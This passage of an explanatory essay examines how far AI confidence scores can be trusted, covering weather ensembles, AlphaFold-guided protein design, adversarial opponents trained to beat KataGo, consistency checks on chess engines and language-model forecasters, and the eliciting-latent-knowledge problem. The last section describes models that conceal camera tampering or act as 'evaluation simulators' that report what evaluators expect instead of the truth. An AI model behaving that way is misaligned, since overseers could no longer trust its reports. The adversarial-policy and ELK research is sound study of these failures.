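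One study compared 20-member ensembles with SEAS5, the European Centre's physics-based seasonal system, on the chance that a winter would fall in the warmest or coldest third of past winters. A forecaster with no information about the coming winter would always say one third. With sea surface temperature anomalies held at their November values, GenCast was barely better than that baseline. Its results lay close to the line on which resolution and miscalibration cancel out in the Brier score. On that line, events given a 70% chance happen only about 52% of the time, which is halfway between 70% and one third.

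When GenCast was given the observed sea temperatures, its temperature probabilities were about as reliable as those from SEAS5. It had therefore learned a realistic relation between sea and air, and its ensemble had a realistic spread when the sea temperatures were correct. In the runs with fixed anomalies, every member received the same sea temperatures, so the ensemble couldn't represent uncertainty about how the ocean would change, which probably explains much of the overconfidence.

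GenCast was given the winter's sea temperatures, which nobody knows in November, so its match with SEAS5 is not a match between two true forecasts. Those temperatures also reveal part of the answer, since air just above the sea is usually close to the sea's temperature. Even with this help, GenCast remained less reliable than SEAS5 for air pressure, and for rainfall both systems stayed close to the line of no skill. Antonio and colleagues plan to connect GenCast to an ocean model, which would have to supply both the sea temperatures and the missing uncertainty about them.

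## Confidence under selection and against opponents

A confidence estimate can lead people to unfamiliar cases. Biologists pursue the protein designs that AlphaFold scores highest, and a Go player who knows a program's weaknesses steers the game towards positions the program misjudges. The estimate is much more likely to be accurate when people use it to choose among existing cases than when they search for new cases that score well.

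### Choosing the highest score

Suppose each case has a true quality that nobody can see and a score that equals the quality plus some noise. Quality and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from quality, so the average quality $Q$ of cases with a score of $s$ is

$$E[Q\mid S=s]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

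| Cases to choose from | Typical highest score | Average quality of the highest scorer | Typical quality of the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The highest scorer among 1,000 cases has a score of about 4.6 but, on average, a quality of 2.3. Anyone who reads the score as the quality will overestimate the quality by about 2.3 points on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. The highest scorer is still a good choice, because a quality of 2.3 is better than that of about 99% of cases.

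A calibrated score would be 2.3 from the start. The highest of 1,000 calibrated scores is still calibrated, because once we know a case's own score, the other 999 add no information about its quality.

This holds only if the score is calibrated at the very top of its range, where there are few cases to check. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a fault that adds 10 points to its score. A calibration test on 500 cases has a 61% chance of including no faulty cases, in which case it would support the rule of halving the score. But the highest scorer among 10,000 cases will almost certainly be a faulty one with a score of about 12. The rule would estimate its quality at 6, when its true quality averages about 1.

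A search makes such failures much more likely because it changes the cases themselves. A program can start with an average case, change it slightly, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat this hundreds of times. If noise is easier to raise than quality, the program may reach a score of 4.6 while quality stays at 0. The calibrated quality estimate of 2.3 is then wrong, even though it was right on average for cases with that score in the original population. The program may also reach scores that almost never occur in that population. A score of 9.2 would turn up about once in 26 billion random cases, so nobody could have checked what quality to expect from it.

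Protein designers and game players can search by creating new cases, but people using weather forecasts can only choose among the days forecast. A hiker, for example, can pick the day with the lowest forecast chance of rain.

### Filtering protein designs

Biologists design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a cell receptor, for use in medicines and sensors. Many earlier designs came from Rosetta, a program that estimates the physical energy of a structure, but few worked. Laboratories tested between 15,000 and 100,000 of these designs against each of ten targets and found between 1 and 584 binders per target.

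*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (Bennett, Coventry and colleagues, 2023) used these results to test whether AlphaFold 2 could tell the binders from the failures. The most useful measure was the predicted aligned error (PAE) between binder and target. Success rates rose sharply when this error averaged below 10 Å.

The researchers then tried this cut-off on four new targets. Rosetta produced about 2 million designs for each target, and the laboratory tested about 20,000 of them. About 15,000 of those tested had passed the older physics-based filters, and about 5,000 (the AlphaFold group) had an average PAE below 10 Å and met some further criteria. For two targets, both groups contained binders, but the AlphaFold group's success rate was 8 times higher for one and 30 times higher for the other. For the remaining two targets, only the AlphaFold group contained binders.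 Neither group contained a binder for a second site on one of the receptors.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the exact ratios are not, because the whole experiment found only 1 to 17 binders per target. For example, ten binders among 5,000 designs against one among 15,000 is a 30-fold difference in success rate, but a second binder in the larger group would halve it. Even if all 17 binders for the best target had come from the AlphaFold group, only about 1 in 300 of that group's designs would have worked. A low PAE was therefore very useful for telling binders from non-binders, but it did not indicate a high probability of binding.

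AlphaFold can judge designed proteins even though they have no evolutionary relatives to align. Bennett and colleagues explain that designed proteins are generally more stable and regular than natural ones, so AlphaFold can predict their structures from a single sequence. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld related sequences and gave AlphaFold candidate structures of varying quality to start from. A combination of AlphaFold's confidence outputs ranked the resulting predictions almost in order of accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.925.

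Selecting predictions by confidence also works for natural complexes. A method called AFSample generates about 5,000 varied predictions for each complex and ranks them by AlphaFold's confidence. It came first for protein assemblies in the 2022 round of CASP, with a DockQ score 0.13 higher than the standard program's.

### Sequences optimised for confidence

In Bennett and colleagues' main test, Rosetta made the designs without using AlphaFold's confidence. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) instead searched for sequences in which AlphaFold had high confidence, aiming for new proteins whose copies would join into symmetric rings. Their program began with a random sequence and altered it step by step, favouring changes that raised the symmetry of the predicted ring and AlphaFold's confidence in it. It typically settled on a well-defined structure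 within a few hundred steps.

Researchers made 150 of the designed proteins in bacteria, all with a pLDDT above 70 and similarly high confidence in the overall shape. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the intended number of chains and the intended mix of helices and strands.

Wicky and colleagues then kept the predicted backbones and replaced the sequences. They used ProteinMPNN, a separate neural network, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and AlphaFold to predict whether these would form the intended ring. They tested 96 of them in the laboratory. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture, 71 of the proteins were produced at high levels, and at least 21 formed the intended assembly.

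The new sequences had to reach a pLDDT of 75, a confidence cut-off hardly stricter than the first one. Among sequences that met it, those that a search had optimised for AlphaFold's confidence were almost certain to fail, while those from another source had a reasonable chance of success.

Wicky and colleagues suspect that the search had overfitted, finding sequences that AlphaFold scores highly but that have unrealistic physical properties. AlphaFold had evaluated hundreds of versions during each search, compared with a few dozen per backbone in the second round. The comparison doesn't isolate overfitting as the cause, because ProteinMPNN may also produce more soluble sequences for other reasons. But a second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, gave confident predictions for almost all the replacement sequences and for few of the originals. Insolubility alone would not obviously explain why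 the two programs' structure predictions differed for the original sequences.

The backbones themselves were often good. Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallise 19 of the redesigned proteins and solved seven structures, which differed from the predictions by a median of only 0.6 Å. Several of these structures looked quite unlike anything in the archive. Proteins that crystallise are probably among the better designs, so the rest may match their predictions less closely.

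Replacing the sequence can't help if the predicted shape is impossible. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes a similar search for coiled proteins, in which some designs failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold 2 confidence scores. The failed designs were beta solenoids, a shape that AlphaFold 2 also predicts with unwarranted confidence for random repeated sequences. The search reached these designs in as few as five generations, much faster than other kinds of solenoid. Its developers at first found this speed promising, but later suspected that the search had converged too early on shapes that no real protein could adopt.

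Searching with AlphaFold doesn't always end this way. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports that 10 to 100% of designs succeeded in experiments, depending on the target. BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 to generate a binder around its target. According to *ProteinMCP*, ProteinMPNN then optimises the sequence and AlphaFold filters the results. This success fits Wicky and colleagues' explanation, since the final sequence doesn't come solely from a search on AlphaFold's confidence. BindCraft's success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Bennett and colleagues, who screened thousands of designs per target and used an older design method.

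### How well confidence ranks newer designs

*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a 2025 meta-analysis, collected 3,766 designed binders that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. It predicted every complex again with several programs and compared more than 200 features of the results. The best single predictor of experimental success was the AlphaFold 3 version of ipSAE, a variant of ipTM. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of the average PAE between the chains, the kind of measure Bennett and colleagues had used.

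To calculate average precision, researchers rank the designs by score. For each design that actually binds, they calculate the share of binders among the designs up to and including that one, and then they average these shares. If the binders rank 1st, 2nd and 6th, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.83. A random order gives an average precision roughly equal to the overall share of binders.

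*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports an average precision of 0.55 for AlphaFold 3 on 3,532 designs from this collection. Of these, 391 (11%) were binders, so the ranking was far better than chance but still put many failures near the top. The meta-analysis found that performance also varied between targets, so a designer can't assume that the average applies to a new target.

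The winner's curse applies to the measures as well as the designs. Someone who tries 200 features on one dataset and reports the best will tend to overstate how good it is, so evidence from other designs is valuable. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, a study of engineered receptors for immune cells, also found ipSAE the most useful cut-off, using a different prediction program. However, some of its designs passed the recommended confidence filters but bound poorly. One design method used too much alanine, an amino acid with a very small side chain, which probably left the binder loosely packed against its target.

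The designs used to test a filter may also differ from those it is later used to screen. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which presents the design program Genie 3, measures success with a filter based on AlphaFold 3. Other researchers had tested that filter on older Rosetta designs, where it already let through many failures. A new generator may make different mistakes, and only new laboratory results can show whether the filter catches them. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) add in *ProtDBench* that studies' computed scores are hard to compare because their evaluation methods differ.

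Shanehsazzadeh's own experiment tested a ranking on new designs. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs for each target in each campaign. The ranking score came mostly from the ipSAE values of three structure predictors. The language models could also optimise their highest-scoring candidates over further rounds, so the experiment involved search as well as selection.

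Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound, compared with 49% of the designs ranked first. The numbers of campaigns and targets imply that the 49% represents 21 of 43 designs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 34 to 64%. Still, the confidence ranking clearly kept some value after optimisation. ProteinMPNN or its soluble variant generated the sequences of most of these designs, which may have limited the kind of overfitting that Wicky and colleagues saw.

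Anthropic makes the models and ran the study, but two outside laboratories measured binding without knowing how the models had ranked the designs. The structure predictors also predicted where and at what angle each design would bind. Nobody determined the structure of any of these complexes by experiment, so some designs may bind at a different place or angle than predicted.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

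In a game, an opponent can search for positions that the system misjudges. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won the first three. In the fourth, Lee played an unexpected move in the centre, move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reportedly posted the program's estimates on Twitter during the game. AlphaGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, which he identified as the mistake, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

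Losing one game from a 70% position is no evidence of poor calibration, but AlphaGo's delay in lowering its estimate is more worrying. If move 79 was the decisive mistake, AlphaGo chose its moves for several turns using an estimate that was much too high. Lee lost the fifth game, so he hadn't found a reliable way to produce such positions.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to find a reliable way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each network played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It could obtain KataGo's output for any position, but not the numbers inside KataGo's network.

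Wang and colleagues' first opponent exploited a detail of the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the same opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

A second opponent, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness in KataGo's play. KataGo would build a large ring of connected stones and fail to defend it, and the opponent would capture the whole ring. The attack also worked against the unrepaired program, as the table shows. The first column gives the number of search steps KataGo used per move, which Go programmers call visits.

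| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Won by the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games, the 72% could be anything from about 58% to 84%, so the last two rows don't show a clear difference between 1 million and 10 million visits.

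In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the opponent captured the ring. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won about 3% of its games against this opponent, so a forecast of 99% was too high by about 96 percentage points. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, says the estimate can stay high for many moves after the position is lost.

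The same estimates were far more accurate when KataGo played itself. Wang and colleagues scored its predictions at each stage of a game against the final result. In the games it lost to the trained opponent, the error stayed well above the self-play level until 40 or 50 moves before the end. A calibration test on self-play games would therefore not have revealed the problem. The opponent's own network, which had learned from games like these, gave less extreme estimates that changed more slowly.

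The trained opponent loses even to amateur Go players. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's and taught it to reach positions that KataGo misjudges. These positions are rare in games between good players. Many Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

People can use it too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since repeated the method against several other leading Go programs.

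Without further training, the opponent also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, apart from a few games against versions with almost no search. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against a repaired version of KataGo from May 2023, and the retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits.

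Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that the convolutional design might explain why the program misjudges large rings.

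| Defended program | Visits per move | Won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table use rings. The variations look slight to a human player and are equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one ring often failed against another. Another new opponent, which did not use rings, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It exploited KataGo's tendency to give away two stones for no benefit in certain positions.

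The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program usually beat every earlier opponent when given a reasonable amount of search. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate opponent against it with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. This opponent won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Testing only this opponent at 4,096 visits would have made the defence look successful, but the opponent in the table won 42% of games even when the program used far more search.

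The vision transformer program also misjudged rings, so the convolutional design is an unlikely cause. The program was somewhat weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, which are much smaller than the standard 19 by 19, so the size of the ring can't fully explain the errors.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, which fits Tesauro's warning that a program may learn values that hold only against itself. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks or a varied population of opponents. The computing required is an obstacle to the first approach. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them.

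## Checking confidence before any outcome is known

In the games that exposed KataGo's 99% estimates, no one could see the error until play was almost over. Researchers can find some errors sooner with what Fluri and colleagues call a consistency check, which asks a system two questions whose answers are logically connected. If a program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give at least a 50% chance that Argentina survives the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one number is wrong.

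A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong, since either raising the 40% to 50% or lowering the 50% to 40% would remove the contradiction. A passed check proves even less, because both answers could still be wrong. A program that gives 50% and 90% would pass even if the true chances were 10% and 70%.

Consistency checks can't replace a calibration test, because a program can contradict itself and still be calibrated. Suppose someone asks a program about rain on the 1,000 days of the earlier example, using two wordings. It answers the first wording as Forecaster A does (always 70%) and the second as Forecaster B does (90% or 50%). Both sets of answers are calibrated, but they differ by 20 points every day. Forecaster C could give a 1% chance of a dry day whenever it gives a 99% chance of rain, and its forecasts would be consistent but still overconfident.

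### Four rules for chess

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 to 1, against four rules that an amateur can verify:

- **Mirrored position:** If White and Black exchange positions, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board symmetry:** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
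- **Recommended move:** The evaluation should also stay the same after the move that Leela considers best.

The last rule allows a little drift because each move removes some uncertainty about the result. The expected drift is about 1 divided by the number of moves left, counting both players' moves, so it is less than 0.02 when 60 moves are left.

The researchers tested the symmetry rule on 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces, and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations of each position's rotated and reflected versions. They tested each of the other rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

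| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. Errors of that size are rare, but the recommended-move test found about 120 of them. The true error rate could be much higher, because the checks miss any mistake that Leela makes in both positions. For example, an engine that wrongly evaluates a fortress as winning will probably evaluate its mirror image the same way.

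In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate was 0%. Leela's evaluation is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Before the move, Black's chance of losing was at most 32%, so the evaluation was at least 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Afterwards it was at most 0. Under the rule, the two evaluations should be equal, but they differ by at least 0.36.

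A person can tell which number was wrong here, because the rook move gives White a chance to checkmate. The 68% was far too high for that move, although Black may have had a better move.

### More search and a hunt for failures

Leela becomes more consistent as it searches more. With no search beyond the position itself, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 11.2% of positions. This fell to 0.2% with a search of 400 positions and 0.03% with 3,200. Smaller changes were more persistent, and the share of positions with a change above 0.05 fell only from 19.5% to 6.5% between those two search sizes.

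Some of this improvement may not reflect greater accuracy. A long search from the first position already covers many of the positions that follow the recommended move, so the two evaluations share much of their evidence.

Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for positions that Leela evaluated differently after the board was rotated 180 degrees. The algorithm started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose two evaluations differed most, and altered them by exchanging or moving pieces. When Leela searched 1,600 positions for each evaluation, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5% of the positions the algorithm tried, compared with 0.05% of random positions.

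Stockfish 15.1 also broke all four rules. The researchers limited its search to about 81,000 positions, which made it as strong as Leela in their tests. Its evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases, compared with 0.01% for Leela. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish gives a 0% or 100% chance of winning much more readily than Leela does.

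With an older, handwritten evaluation, Stockfish had to search 4.1 million positions to match its strength with the neural network, and the figure was then 1.4%. When it searched only 81,000 positions, it was about as inconsistent as with the neural network, or more so, which suggests that the extra search reduced the inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues see the large disagreements as some evidence that Stockfish's estimated winning chances weren't calibrated. That evidence is weak, because the rain example shows that calibrated estimates can disagree too.

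### KataGo's prediction of its own error

KataGo estimates how much its evaluation will change. The docs.rs documentation for *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a software library that reads KataGo's output, lists one "short-term uncertainty" for the chance of winning and another for the score.

The network learns these outputs from self-play. It forecasts how KataGo's search will evaluate the game over the next few moves, and the training program compares this forecast with what the search finds. If the network forecasts a 60% chance of winning and the search soon settles on 75%, the error is 15 points. The uncertainty output learns to predict the square of that error.

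AlphaFold's confidence head learned from experimental structures, but KataGo's uncertainty output learns from KataGo's own later evaluations. It should be good at flagging a complicated fight that a few more moves will settle, but it has little chance of flagging a mistake that the network and the search share. In the games KataGo lost to trained opponents, a low predicted error would have matched the training target until just before KataGo's estimate collapsed.

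### Language models that forecast events

Consistency checks are more useful for forecasts of world events, where the outcome may be years away. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, the chance that it wouldn't. In 10.9% of 175 pairs, the sum differed from 100% by more than 20 percentage points. Instructing GPT-4 to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between different wordings of the same question became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

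The researchers also tested bail decisions, for which an outcome may never exist. A worse criminal record should never help a suspect. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), however, an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, denied bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can charge it 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and another 60 cents for the same bet on the Republicans. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

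The actual measure assumes a standard kind of automated betting market, in which prices move as people trade. For an event with a stated chance of $p$ and its opposite with a stated chance of $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right),$$

which is zero when $p+q=1$. Chances of 50% and 60% give about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing a check. Chances of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but give 0.057. The measure is stricter there because a small error matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

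The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models, using questions that had since been resolved. Some questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. For some of the checks, the table gives the correlation between the forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

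| Check | What should hold | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same chance in both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either event | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions. Some of its success may be luck, since it was the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters. General ability may also explain some of it, since better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test with no forecasting in it, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks combined.

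These correlations compare forecasters, so they may help someone choose between two models, but they don't give the chance that a particular 80% forecast is right. The Brier score also combines calibration with resolution, so the correlations don't show which of the two is correlated with consistency.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly without knowing anything, and earns a Brier score of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. Training a model to pass these checks may therefore make them useless as a sign of accuracy, much as searching for high AlphaFold confidence produced proteins that didn't work.

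Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can then find out whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

### The AI forecasters of 2026

Metaculus (February 2026) reported that its selected Pro Forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July 2026, a Forecasting Research Institute analysis had found that the best AI systems' scores on the ForecastBench benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

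On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest had hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places.

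The win doesn't settle whether AI now beats the best humans, because the Cup is separate from Metaculus's comparison with its Pro Forecasters. While the contest was still running, Telling the Future described such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters these contests, so he or she had reason to present the results as stronger evidence.

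Winning also doesn't prove that the AI's percentages are calibrated, since a miscalibrated forecaster like C can beat a calibrated one like A. Telling the Future says that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Its Brier score was 0.152. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, made the Brier score 1.7% worse. GPT-5.1 therefore had no simple, stable bias that this method could remove, though it may still have been overconfident on some kinds of question.

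Removing the contradictions had mixed effects on accuracy. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction makes both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast less accurate, because it was already right.

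On the real questions, a correction of this kind improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction but made the score 4.0% worse. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers did best. It left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when the researchers withheld the reasoning. These results suggest that a contradiction is most useful as a reason to look at the evidence again.

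Testing newer models on past events requires evidence that they haven't already learned the answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures the accuracy and calibration of ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. Most of the models came out after that date. Without access to any documents, the best model scored 55 on an accuracy index where always answering 50% scores 50, so the models don't appear to have memorised the outcomes.

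AI forecasters may be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new test is in progress. If the law never passes, a forecast of its effects can't be checked against an outcome. The conditional rule can still reveal a contradiction in the forecast, but a system can satisfy the rule and be wrong about the law's effects.

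## Whether the record carries over to questions no one can check

A legislator may want to use an AI system's forecast of a law's effects when deciding how to vote, even if no outcome will ever test it. If the system states 90% confidence, the legislator needs a reason to believe that number. One possible reason is the record of systems such as AlphaFold and GenCast, whose confidence matched the answers fairly well once they arrived. The argument has four premises:

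1. Some AI systems predict more accurately than human experts.
2. Their confidence matched outcomes that no expert could have judged beforehand.
3. It matched because the systems learned from outcomes and not from human opinion.
4. Questions whose answers nobody will ever check are similar in the ways that matter.

If all four assumptions are true, people should trust a superhuman system's confidence even where they will never learn the answer. The first three hold up reasonably well for AlphaFold and the weather ensembles. The fourth, that the questions people can't check are similar to those they can, is much harder to establish, partly because the earlier estimates became good through learning from outcomes, and uncheckable questions provide none.

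### Accuracy and confidence where answers arrived

A system that is superhuman on one measure may not be on another. DeepMind's hurricane model often beats human forecasters on a storm's track but not on its strength, and KataGo, which is stronger than any professional at Go, loses to a program that amateurs can beat. Limiting the argument to tasks on which a system has clearly beaten the experts works for past cases, because researchers could compare the predictions with outcomes. Nobody can do that for a question without an outcome, so anyone who applies the argument to such a question is assuming that the system is better than the experts.

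The systems' confidence also didn't always match outcomes. pLDDT was off by about one point on average, but raw ipTM, read as the chance of a high-quality antibody complex, was 33 points too high. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% in games it was about to lose. Some of these errors were easy to correct, as when Sagadinov and colleagues recalibrated ipTM, but every such correction used known outcomes. If nobody can check the answers, users have only the uncorrected score and can't detect even an error as large as ipTM's.

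### Learning from outcomes

Training penalized AlphaFold's confidence head and FGN's ensemble for missing the reference result, regardless of what experts believed. This is a good explanation of how their confidence can be right where experts have no opinion or are mistaken.

However, people help produce the reference results, and a system can learn the errors in them if those errors follow a pattern. This is how GenCast learned to predict tropical cyclones that are too weak. AlphaFold seems to have learned less from the mistakes people make when building protein models, since its predictions have exposed some of them. Those mistakes are probably too rare and irregular to learn.

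Researchers could detect GenCast's bias because analysts keep a separate record of observed storms. A question without an outcome has no such record, so developers have to train on something else, often people's judgments of the system's answers. It is then hard to train the system to report information it has about things its trainers cannot observe, a problem AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is happening. The model may have information about the tampering that doesn't appear in the predicted footage. Its predictions could have a perfect record without revealing whether the people in front of the cameras were safe.

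*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a simpler case, in a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics. A network learns from a few hundred days of observations to predict the planets' positions, and astronomers can check each prediction. If they also wanted the network to report the planets' masses, they would have no measured masses to train it on, however accurately it predicted positions.

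In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the problem a mathematical form. They describe an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers can mark its answers about rainfall, but if nobody measured the sunshine, they can't check its answers about that. An honest reporter gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the weather. What they call an evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible in training:

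- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

GenCast's weak cyclones are a mild example of learnable mistakes. The second result holds because an honest system and an evaluation simulator give the same answers in training, so no one can tell them apart by their marks. For example, suppose a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. If it is then given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, an honest system would report the bug, while an evaluation simulator would call the code correct.

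The proof doesn't show how likely a dishonest system is, and it assumes that the training method doesn't favour any one system among those that perform equally well. A method that examined a system's internal workings might be able to favour the honest one, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research into such methods.

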